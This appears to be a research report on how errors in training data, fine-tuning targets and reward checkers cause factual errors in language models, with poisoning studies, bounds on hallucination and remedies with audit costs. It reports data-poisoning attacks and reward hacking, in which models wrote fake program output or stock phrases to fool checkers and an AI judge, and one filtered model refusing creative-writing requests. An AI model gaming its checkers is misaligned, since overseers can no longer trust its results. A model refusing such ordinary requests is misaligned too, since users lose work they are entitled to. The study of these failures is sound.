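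| Share of training statements that were false | Share of answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, up to about 64% |

The models showed little sign of the strong filtering seen in Abreu and colleagues' experiment, probably because each false statement repeated the same mistake. False statements made up a smaller share of the models' answers than of the training text, but largely because 25–35% of answers typically matched neither the true nor the false version. If 30% were of this kind, then at the lowest dose about 10% of the remaining answers were false, the same share as in the training text. At the 50% dose, about 43% were false. Some of the false answers at the lowest dose may also be errors that the models would have made anyway.

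The number of documents matters as well as their share. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), a model with 8 billion weights learned from documents about 40 false facts. It accepted them 8% of the time after one document per fact, 28% after 100 and 32% after 500. In *Believe It or Not*, models typically accepted false claims after 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, and less plausible claims needed more. These thresholds depend on the models and tests, but in both studies a falsehood usually needed many documents to have its full effect.

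Repeating the same documents doesn't always teach a model a claim as well as using varied ones. When *Believe It or Not* compared runs with the same total amount of training, a small set of documents repeated many times worked well for teaching plausible claims. For one very implausible claim, cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 lowered a measure of the model's acceptance from 80% to 50%. A myth that people retell in their own words may therefore influence a model more than one that websites copy word for word.

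#### Small doses of medical misinformation

Alber, Yang and colleagues used a much smaller dose in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. They found that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content, as quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. The misinformation consisted of 2,000 AI-written articles. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the increase was in responses to prompts designed to draw out harmful content, and scores on standard language tests didn't change.

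The false articles made up only 0.001% of the corpus but a much larger share of its text about vaccines. If the original corpus had contained 20 million tokens about vaccines, the false articles would have made up about 5% of the text on that subject. The second percentage is much more useful for predicting the effect on answers about vaccines. An error rate averaged over a whole corpus can therefore be tiny while the error rate for a single subject is high.

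TechSpot reports that more than 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information at the 0.001% dose. Some of those answers would have been wrong without the added articles, so the inherited share is smaller. The experiment imitated a deliberate attack with 2,000 articles on one subject, so it doesn't show the effect of the same number of ordinary mistakes scattered over thousands of subjects.

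#### Effects beyond the direct answer

Tian and Rizoiu show that the measured effect also depends on how the models are questioned. Besides their bushfire experiment, they trained eight models on 1,000 false statements about each of several capitals, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". When they directly compared the probabilities of the true and false capitals, the models favoured the false one in 95.8–100% of cases.

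They then tested the models in a game. A program showed a model eight cities and asked it seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of a certain four cities. The program then picked the city that best fitted the answers. It picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often after false training than after the same amount of truthful training. But false training also led to other wrong choices. With one model, accuracy fell by 26.4 points, although the program picked the false capital only 10.3 points more often. A falsehood can therefore cause errors that don't repeat it, and searching the corpus for those wrong answers wouldn't find their source.

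More training doesn't necessarily undo the damage. In one experiment, 2,048 further training steps on text that didn't mention the affected countries increased the number of answers naming the false capital from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the correct capitals restored the direct answers. But when false statements had replaced the true ones, the corrected model got only 10.8% of games right, below the 12.5% expected from random choice. A model that had never learned the falsehoods got 88.4% right after the same extra training. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, the corrected model still got 82.7% right. These corrections used small models and few runs, so they show that lasting damage is possible but don't establish that it is common.

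Tian and Rizoiu also tested the two mistakes in the bushfire story separately. Some passages gave the correct number, 24, but called the charges "arrests for arson". Models trained on these passages included the claim of arrests in 58.3% of their answers. Other passages gave the wrong number, 183, with the correct legal wording. Models trained on those repeated 183 in 41.7% of their answers, but none of the answers mentioned arrests for arson. A false sentence can thus contain several errors that a model learns separately, which is another reason to count errors by claim.

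### Errors that arise from correct text

A model trained on a perfectly accurate corpus would still make factual errors. For example, *HALOGEN* looked for the sources of meetings that models had invented between historical figures, and rarely found a possible one. Kalai and colleagues partly explain such errors with a proof that links producing true statements to recognising them, which sounds like an easier task.

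Take a set of statements, half of them from an error-free corpus and half random but plausible falsehoods. A base model can sort them if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of plausible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × (share of statements sorted wrongly) − *V*/*E* − *δ*.

Here *V* is the number of valid statements, so *V*/*E* is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, *δ*, measures poor calibration as the difference between how often the model's own statements exceed the threshold and how often the corpus's do. If a model can't distinguish someone's real birthday from the other 364 dates, it will sort many of them wrongly, and when it has to name a date it will usually name a false one.

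Kalai and colleagues' bound from facts that appear only once relies on a method that goes back to Alan Turing for estimating how much a sample has missed. Let *s* be the number of questions that the corpus answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples *N*. For facts that follow no pattern, the full bound is

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*,

where *E* is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. It holds with a probability of at least 99%.

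For birthdays *E* is 364, so the second term is about 0.5 percentage points. With a billion training examples, the third term is also about 0.5 points. If *s* is 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated, at least about 19% of its answers will be wrong. With a million examples, the third term is nearly 12 points, and the minimum falls to about 8%. Kalai and colleagues also show that a suitable algorithm can keep the error rate close to *s*, so for facts of this kind the bound can't be made much stronger.

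#### What the bound assumes

The proof assumes that every answer in the corpus is correct, that each right answer is random and unrelated to the others, and that there is only one way to state it. It also assumes that people ask each question as frequently as the corpus covers it. Real questions don't fit these assumptions well. A name can suggest a person's nationality, and a model can estimate someone's birth year from when they went to university. Users who mostly ask about famous people will see fewer errors than the bound suggests, while a test about obscure people will produce more.

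The bound also applies only to base models, and only if they are well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps the calibration error *δ* small, because otherwise simply rescaling the model's probabilities would lower its training penalty. Later training can increase *δ*. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning but less closely afterwards. When *δ* is large, the formula no longer guarantees many errors. Kalai and colleagues note that a program could avoid hallucinations entirely by answering only what it can with a database of answers and a calculator, and saying "I don't know" to any other question.

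The bound also doesn't show that missing facts cause most errors in current models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that many errors are failures to recall facts that the model has stored. These failures can also arise from correct text, but the birthday argument doesn't explain why.

#### What happens when the corpus contains errors too

Kalai and colleagues expect a corpus with mistakes to produce higher error rates than one without them. They mention "garbage in, garbage out" as a separate cause of error and cite evidence that models copy falsehoods, but consider the point too obvious to need formal treatment. Their expectation is reasonable for rare facts and for errors that many sources repeat. It needn't hold for every mistake, because a model that gives the most common version of a fact can still be right when a few sources make independent mistakes.

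Rare facts are affected by both problems. If the corpus never mentions a fact, the model has to guess. If it mentions the fact once, nothing can outvote a mistake in that mention. Suppose that 20% of the questions on a test are about facts that the corpus never mentions, 20% are about facts with one mention, and 60% are about facts with five. Each mention has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the model learns them all, always gives the most common version and always guesses wrongly when it has none:

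| Mentions in the corpus | Share of questions | Wrong answers if errors are independent | Wrong answers if the five mentions are copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% of all questions | 20% of all questions |
| One | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| Five | 60% | 0.5% | 6% |
| Total | 100% | 22.5% | 28% |

When 10% of the mentions in the corpus are wrong and the errors are independent, they account for 2.5 of the model's 22.5 points of error, or 11%. When the same share is wrong but the errors are copied, they account for 8 of 28 points, or 29%.

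## Training on texts and answers that people got wrong

People also make mistakes in the examples that developers use after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate texts, so it pushes the model towards any mistakes in them, even ones the model would never have made. In reinforcement learning, the mistakes are often in the target answers that determine which of the model's replies earn a reward. A wrong target answer can reward a wrong reply only if the model sometimes gives that reply.

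### Why imitation teaches unsupported details

Fine-tuning normally uses the same penalty as pretraining, −log *p* for each word of the target text. Suppose that people write replies based on a short passage, and half of the replies add a detail that isn't in the passage. A model that adds a detail half the time has an average penalty of 0.69 for that choice. A more careful model that adds one only 1% of the time has an average penalty of

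0.5 × (−log 0.01) + 0.5 × (−log 0.99) ≈ 2.31.

The careful model's penalty is more than three times as high, so training moves it towards adding details, whether or not they are true.

Replies that the source text did not fully support were very common in the conversations that researchers once trained chatbots on. Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) examined three collections of these conversations in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*. In one of them, Wizard of Wikipedia, a crowd worker discusses a topic with a partner and can draw on a passage of about 27 words. Two linguists checked 200 replies against the passages and found that 19.7% were entirely unsupported and 42.3% were partly unsupported, a total of 62%. Less specialised annotators checked 4,000 replies and put the total at 74.4%. The linguists' totals for the other two collections were 66.5% and 63.9%.

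These rates can include true replies, because Dziri and colleagues call any reply a hallucination if the passage doesn't fully support it. A remark such as "I had one as a child" would count. About half of the hallucinations in Wizard of Wikipedia were opinions, feelings or personal experiences, and the rest included facts that the worker happened to know. Nobody measured how many of the replies were false.

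The linguists then judged 200 replies from each of three models trained on Wizard of Wikipedia. At least part of the reply was unsupported in 81.2% of GPT-2's replies, 68.5% of DoHA's and 36.0% of CTRL's. CTRL is a version of GPT-2 with extra signals that steer it towards objective, supported sentences. With samples of this size, the gap between DoHA and the human writers could be due to chance, but the gap for GPT-2 could not, so GPT-2's rate is higher than imitation alone would produce. Dziri and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including habits from pretraining and the method of sampling words, but they didn't test them. They also didn't train the models on corrected replies, so their figures don't show how much of the problem came from Wizard of Wikipedia.

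CTRL's figure was lower, but 42.0% of its replies were supported and didn't fit the conversation, usually because the model had copied large parts of the passage. Only 19.5% were both supported and a sensible response to the partner, compared with 24.1% of the human replies.

News summaries can cause the same problem. An editor summarising an article may add a first name or a date from memory. A model that learns to produce this summary from the article alone has to supply a detail that the article doesn't contain. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), cited by Dziri and colleagues, found that training a summarisation model can become unstable because the model has to give a high probability to every human-written text, including the faulty ones. One remedy is to remove the faulty examples. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study of a similar task, answering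 questions from retrieved documents. The model's answers became more faithful to the documents when unfaithful answers were removed from its training data.

### How a true answer can teach a model to guess

A target text can be true and still make a model less accurate. Suppose a target answer gives the birth date of a minor composer, and the base model never learned that date. Fine-tuning raises the probability of that date, but it may also teach the model to give exact dates for obscure people in general, even though it will have to guess most of them.

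Becker and colleagues tested this with answers from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. They first estimated which claims in the answers the base model, Qwen3 4B, had already learned. For each claim, another model wrote five questions, and the base model answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two of the questions got an answer that agreed with it and no more than two got one that contradicted it. By this test, 20.6% of the 39,853 claims that depended on factual or similar knowledge were unknown.

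They then fine-tuned the model on three versions of the same 1,777 answers. The factual claims they kept were all known in one version, half known in another and all unknown in the third. Each version also included the same 302 refusals. They asked each model for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia, which supported 51.8% of them after training on known claims, 39.5% after the mixture and 39.1% after training on unknown claims. On a second test with 500 more varied subjects, the figures were 84.7%, 78.7% and 79.0%.

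This is good evidence that unknown facts in target texts can cause false claims, although the effect doesn't grow steadily with the share of unknown facts. The comparison doesn't fully isolate this effect, because the answers with only known claims were also longer, averaging 16.5 claims instead of 12.6.

At least two mechanisms are possible. Becker and colleagues argue that the model learns to answer when it doesn't know. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) argues instead that learning new facts makes a model forget old ones. Its authors fine-tune a model on a mixture of known and unknown facts, then test it on other facts it knew beforehand. Both may well happen, but forgetting doesn't easily explain the refusals in Becker and colleagues' experiment. The model trained on known claims declined to write 214 of the 500 biographies, while the one trained on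 unknown claims declined four. Both models had seen the same number of refusals in training, so the difference suggests that the second had become more willing to guess.

### When the wrong answer earns the reward

In the usual form of reinforcement learning for mathematics, the model answers each question several times. A program gives a score of 1 to each reply that matches the target answer and 0 to the others, then calculates

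advantage = (score − average score for the group) / (standard deviation of the group's scores).

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely. If the target answer is wrong and no reply matches it, every score is zero, so no reply has a positive advantage and the model learns nothing from the question. If a reply does match the wrong answer, training reinforces the mistake. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong target answer "inactive" in the first case and "active" in the second.

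Inactive errors still waste training data. Yang and colleagues trained a model on 800 mathematics problems after replacing some of the target answers with text that the model would almost never produce. The model averaged 44.5% on six mathematics tests when they replaced 10% of the answers, and 36.1% when they replaced half.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 supposedly wrong training answers from an earlier study and found that eight were right. Some problems had more than one valid answer, and in other cases the checking program failed to recognise the right answer in a different format. The earlier study was one of several that had suggested wrong target answers hardly matter. In it, a model trained only on supposedly wrong answers scored within five percentage points of a model trained on correct ones. Using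 GPT-5 Pro, a checking program and manual checks, Zhu and Kang removed the right answers, which made up 16.4% of the supposedly wrong set, leaving 12,769 problems whose answers were almost all wrong.

Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems with wrong answers and compared it with the same model trained on correct answers. Training on wrong answers lowered the share of test questions the model answered correctly by 9.0 percentage points on the MATH-500 test, and by 10.0 and 8.5 points on two groups of competition problems. The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. When only 10% of the target answers were wrong, the share fell by 1.5 points.

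The wrong answers in this experiment were especially harmful because Qwen2.5-Math-7B had produced them itself. The model matched them easily, and its average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct answers. Human mistakes may overlap less with a model's own, but mistakes that the model rarely makes can also do damage. When Zhu and Kang used random answers, accuracy fell below that of the base model before this training, which is hard to explain if the model simply learns nothing from wrong answers it rarely gives.

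Zhu and Kang's second experiment used real human errors from BIRD, a collection of questions about databases, each with a query in the language SQL that should retrieve the answer. They drew 600 items at random from its training set. One author proposed a correction where necessary, and another person checked it. They corrected 372 items, or 62%. They then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion weights, on the original items and on the corrected ones. On a separately corrected test, accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 percentage points lower after training on the originals than after training on the corrected items.

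This is close to the comparison that defines an inherited error, since only the faulty queries changed. But the loss was measured on database queries, and nobody has shown that it would be the same for factual questions. BIRD's error rate is also extreme, and a set with 5% wrong answers would presumably do much less harm.

### Why some experiments find that errors hardly matter

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. They trained a model to write short Python programs and corrupted some of the test results that determined its reward. In their main experiment, they sometimes reversed the results for all the replies to a problem at once, so that good programs scored badly and bad ones scored well. When this happened 20% of the time, the model's average test score was within one percentage point of the 89.0% it reached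 with correct results. At 30%, the loss was about two points. The 20% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

The model could still learn despite these errors because they were redrawn at random each time it was trained on the same problem, so they tended to cancel out. If *p* is the chance of a reversal, the average advantage is (1 − 2*p*) times the correct one. At 20%, it keeps the correct sign and 60% of its size. Plesner and colleagues note that their experiments don't cover a checker that makes the same mistake every time.

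#### The theory behind "rate, not fate"

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, provide a more general theory of random errors. It depends on a single number:

*J* = share of right replies that earn the reward − share of wrong replies that earn it.

If *x* is the probability that the model answers a question wrongly, then in the simplest case it changes at the rate

−*η* × (*J*/*σ*) × *x*²(1 − *x*)²,

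where *η* is the learning rate and *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards. If *J* is positive, wrong answers become steadily rarer, however noisy the reward. If it is zero, training has no direction, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. According to the theory, errors that leave *J* positive only slow learning down and don't change where it ends.

Rad and colleagues tested this by training a model with 3 billion weights to write Python programs. Before training, it solved 12.8% of the test problems on its first attempt:

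| Wrong programs rewarded | Right programs not rewarded | *J* | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Learning changed direction where the theory predicted. All the noisy runs stopped after 1,410 training steps, when those with more errors were still behind, so the experiment doesn't show that the noisy runs would eventually have caught up. Developers often add a penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. Rad and colleagues show that with such a penalty, errors lower the final accuracy too.

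#### Why a wrong target answer is different

The theory applies to each question separately, which helps explain why Zhu and Kang's results were so much worse. If the target answer to a question is wrong, right replies never earn the reward. The first term in *J* is then zero, so *J* can't be positive, and it is negative if the model ever gives the wrong answer that the target requires. If 10% of the target answers in a training set are wrong, *J* is 1 for nine questions in ten and zero or less for the tenth. More training can't fix the tenth, even though the average *J* looks excellent at a little under 0.9. Mistakes in target answers, like errors in a corpus, tend to cancel out when they are random but not when they are repeated.

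A checker that consistently rewards some irrelevant feature can do more damage than a few wrong answers. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. When the checker also accepted answers that were close, accuracy rose and then stalled. When it accepted any reply containing the word "python", the model learned to write fake program output with arbitrary numbers. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, report that the model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The checker's error rate at the start of training doesn't predict such a collapse, because the model can learn to trigger an error that was rare at first.

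How much wrong answers in training harm a model also depends on the model and the subject. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that a Llama model trained on mathematics and a Qwen model trained on graph problems did worse on new questions once half of the target answers were wrong. The Llama model received about the same reward in training no matter how many of the answers were wrong, which suggests that it was memorising them.

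Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a checker makes mistakes than on whether the model can find and exploit them. The experiments in this section are consistent with that. But 44 of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, mostly on mathematics, so the evidence is much narrower than one would expect from 46 studies.

### Comparing the remedies

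| Remedy | What it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the target | Reviewers with good sources | High cost; reviewers may believe the same falsehood |
| Remove doubtful examples or claims | A way to identify them | Losing true details and difficult questions |
| Reduce their influence | An estimate of how often, or where, errors occur | The estimate may not fit the actual errors |
| Use several annotators | Two or three times as much labour | Annotators may share a misconception |
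| Have a model rewrite the target | A capable model and a test of what the trained model knows | Shorter answers and unnecessary refusals |
| Use the trained model's most common answer | Many attempts at each question | Reinforcing a mistake that the model makes consistently |
| Reward checked facts | A reliable fact-checker | The model may learn to exploit the checker |

The evidence is strongest for correcting targets, because Zhu and Kang measured the effect on real human mistakes. Having a second person check each correction also seems sensible, although they didn't compare this with using one person. More annotators wouldn't have solved the problem in Wizard of Wikipedia, and clearer instructions would have helped more. The workers had little incentive to stick to the passage, so a second worker would probably have added different opinions.

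Becker and colleagues compared several ways to filter or rewrite target texts. These are their results for the 500 biographies:

| Target texts used in fine-tuning | Claims with support | Number of supported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original human answers | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| The base model's own answers | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 |
| The base model's answers, checked against Wikipedia and rewritten | 42.3% | 3,663 | 6 |
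| Human answers without claims the base model was unsure of | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 |
| Human answers without claims the base model couldn't recall | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

The models also differed greatly in how much they wrote, which the percentages don't show. The model trained on the original answers made about 9,000 unsupported claims (5,061 / 0.36 − 5,061). Removing uncertain claims from the training answers reduced that number to about 6,100, with almost no loss of supported claims. Removing claims the model couldn't recall reduced it to about 2,000, but also halved the number of supported claims. This stricter method suits a medical adviser better than a general encyclopedia. It can also make a model refuse requests for no good reason. On a test of following instructions, the strictly filtered model refused 30 of 541 prompts, most of which were requests for creative writing.

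The evidence for reducing the influence of doubtful examples is weaker. *PRISM* (2026) describes imitation methods that use "softer" targets, which don't require the model to put all its probability on the exact next word. This can make a model less overconfident, but it doesn't distinguish true targets from false ones. For rewards, researchers have developed formulas that correct for a known error rate. Zhu and Kang tested one when half of the target answers were wrong. Accuracy didn't improve consistently, even though they supplied the true error rate, which a developer wouldn't normally know. The formula assumes that errors are random, but the errors in this test weren't.

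Yang and colleagues replace a target answer with the model's most frequent answer if that answer stays the same and becomes more common during training. When half of the target answers had been swapped for unlikely text, this method raised average accuracy from 36.1% to 44.9%, about the same as when only 10% were wrong. It works when the model has learned enough from the correct examples to solve the others. It is poorly suited to popular misconceptions, because the model's most frequent answer may be the misconception.

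Developers can also reward a model for claims that a fact-checker confirms, rather than for similarity to a human text. An unsupported detail then gets no reward, even if a person wrote it. But fact-checkers make mistakes too. The audit of VeriScore described earlier implies that, in an answer with 100 claims, the program would accept about 92% of the supported claims and 16% of the unsupported ones, so *J* would be about 0.76. A model should still learn in the right direction if the program's mistakes were random, but they probably aren't, and the model might learn to make vague claims that are easy to confirm. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which standard opening phrases could fool an AI judge. After training, 94% of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". A developer who uses this method therefore needs people to read samples throughout training.

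### How to audit a training set

A developer can decide what to do with a small sample:

1. Define an error before looking for any. For texts to imitate, count false claims, claims that the supplied passage doesn't support, and true claims that the base model doesn't know separately. For target answers, also look for questions with more than one right answer.
2. Draw 100 examples at random and have two people judge each one independently. If they find no errors, the true rate is probably below 3%, and a full clean-up may not be worth the money.
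3. If they do find errors in target answers, have the model attempt those questions several times. Where it often gives the same wrong answer, correct the target first, because training would reinforce the mistake. Where no one can establish the right answer, remove the question.
4. For texts to imitate, remove false claims. If the model doesn't know a true claim, remove the claim or give the model a passage that contains it.
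5. Train a small model on the original set and on the repaired one, with several runs of each. Count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, since a model can reduce its errors just by refusing more.

If two people each check the same 100 answers from a set of 10,000 target answers, at 10 minutes per check and $40 an hour, the audit takes 33 hours in total and costs about $1,300. If they find 12 wrong answers, the error rate in the whole set is probably between 7% and 20%, and the best estimate is 1,200 wrong answers.

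Having two people check everything would take 3,333 hours and cost about $133,000. A developer could spend much less by first checking the questions on which several strong models disagree with the target answer. Suppose there are 1,500 of these, including 900 of the 1,200 wrong answers. Checking them costs $20,000, or about $22 for each error found, and leaves 300 wrong answers, or 3%. Finding those would cost another $113,000, or nearly $380 each. Judging by Zhu and Kang's result for 10% wrong answers, going from 12% to 3% might raise accuracy by a little over one percentage point, so a developer might reasonably stop at 3%. Deleting all 1,500 flagged questions would avoid the checking but would also discard 600 correct answers, many of them probably to difficult questions.

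Correcting training texts can cost far less if models do it instead of people. Becker and colleagues paid $43.98 to process 3,468 examples, or about 1.3 cents each, not counting the cost of running the base model. People would still need to check a sample of the rewritten texts, since the rewriting model can introduce new errors.

As with the answer key of a test, people should also check a sample of the target answers that the models didn't flag, in case the models made the same mistake as the person who wrote the answer. With 300 errors left among those 8,500 answers, a sample of 100 would contain three or four on average.
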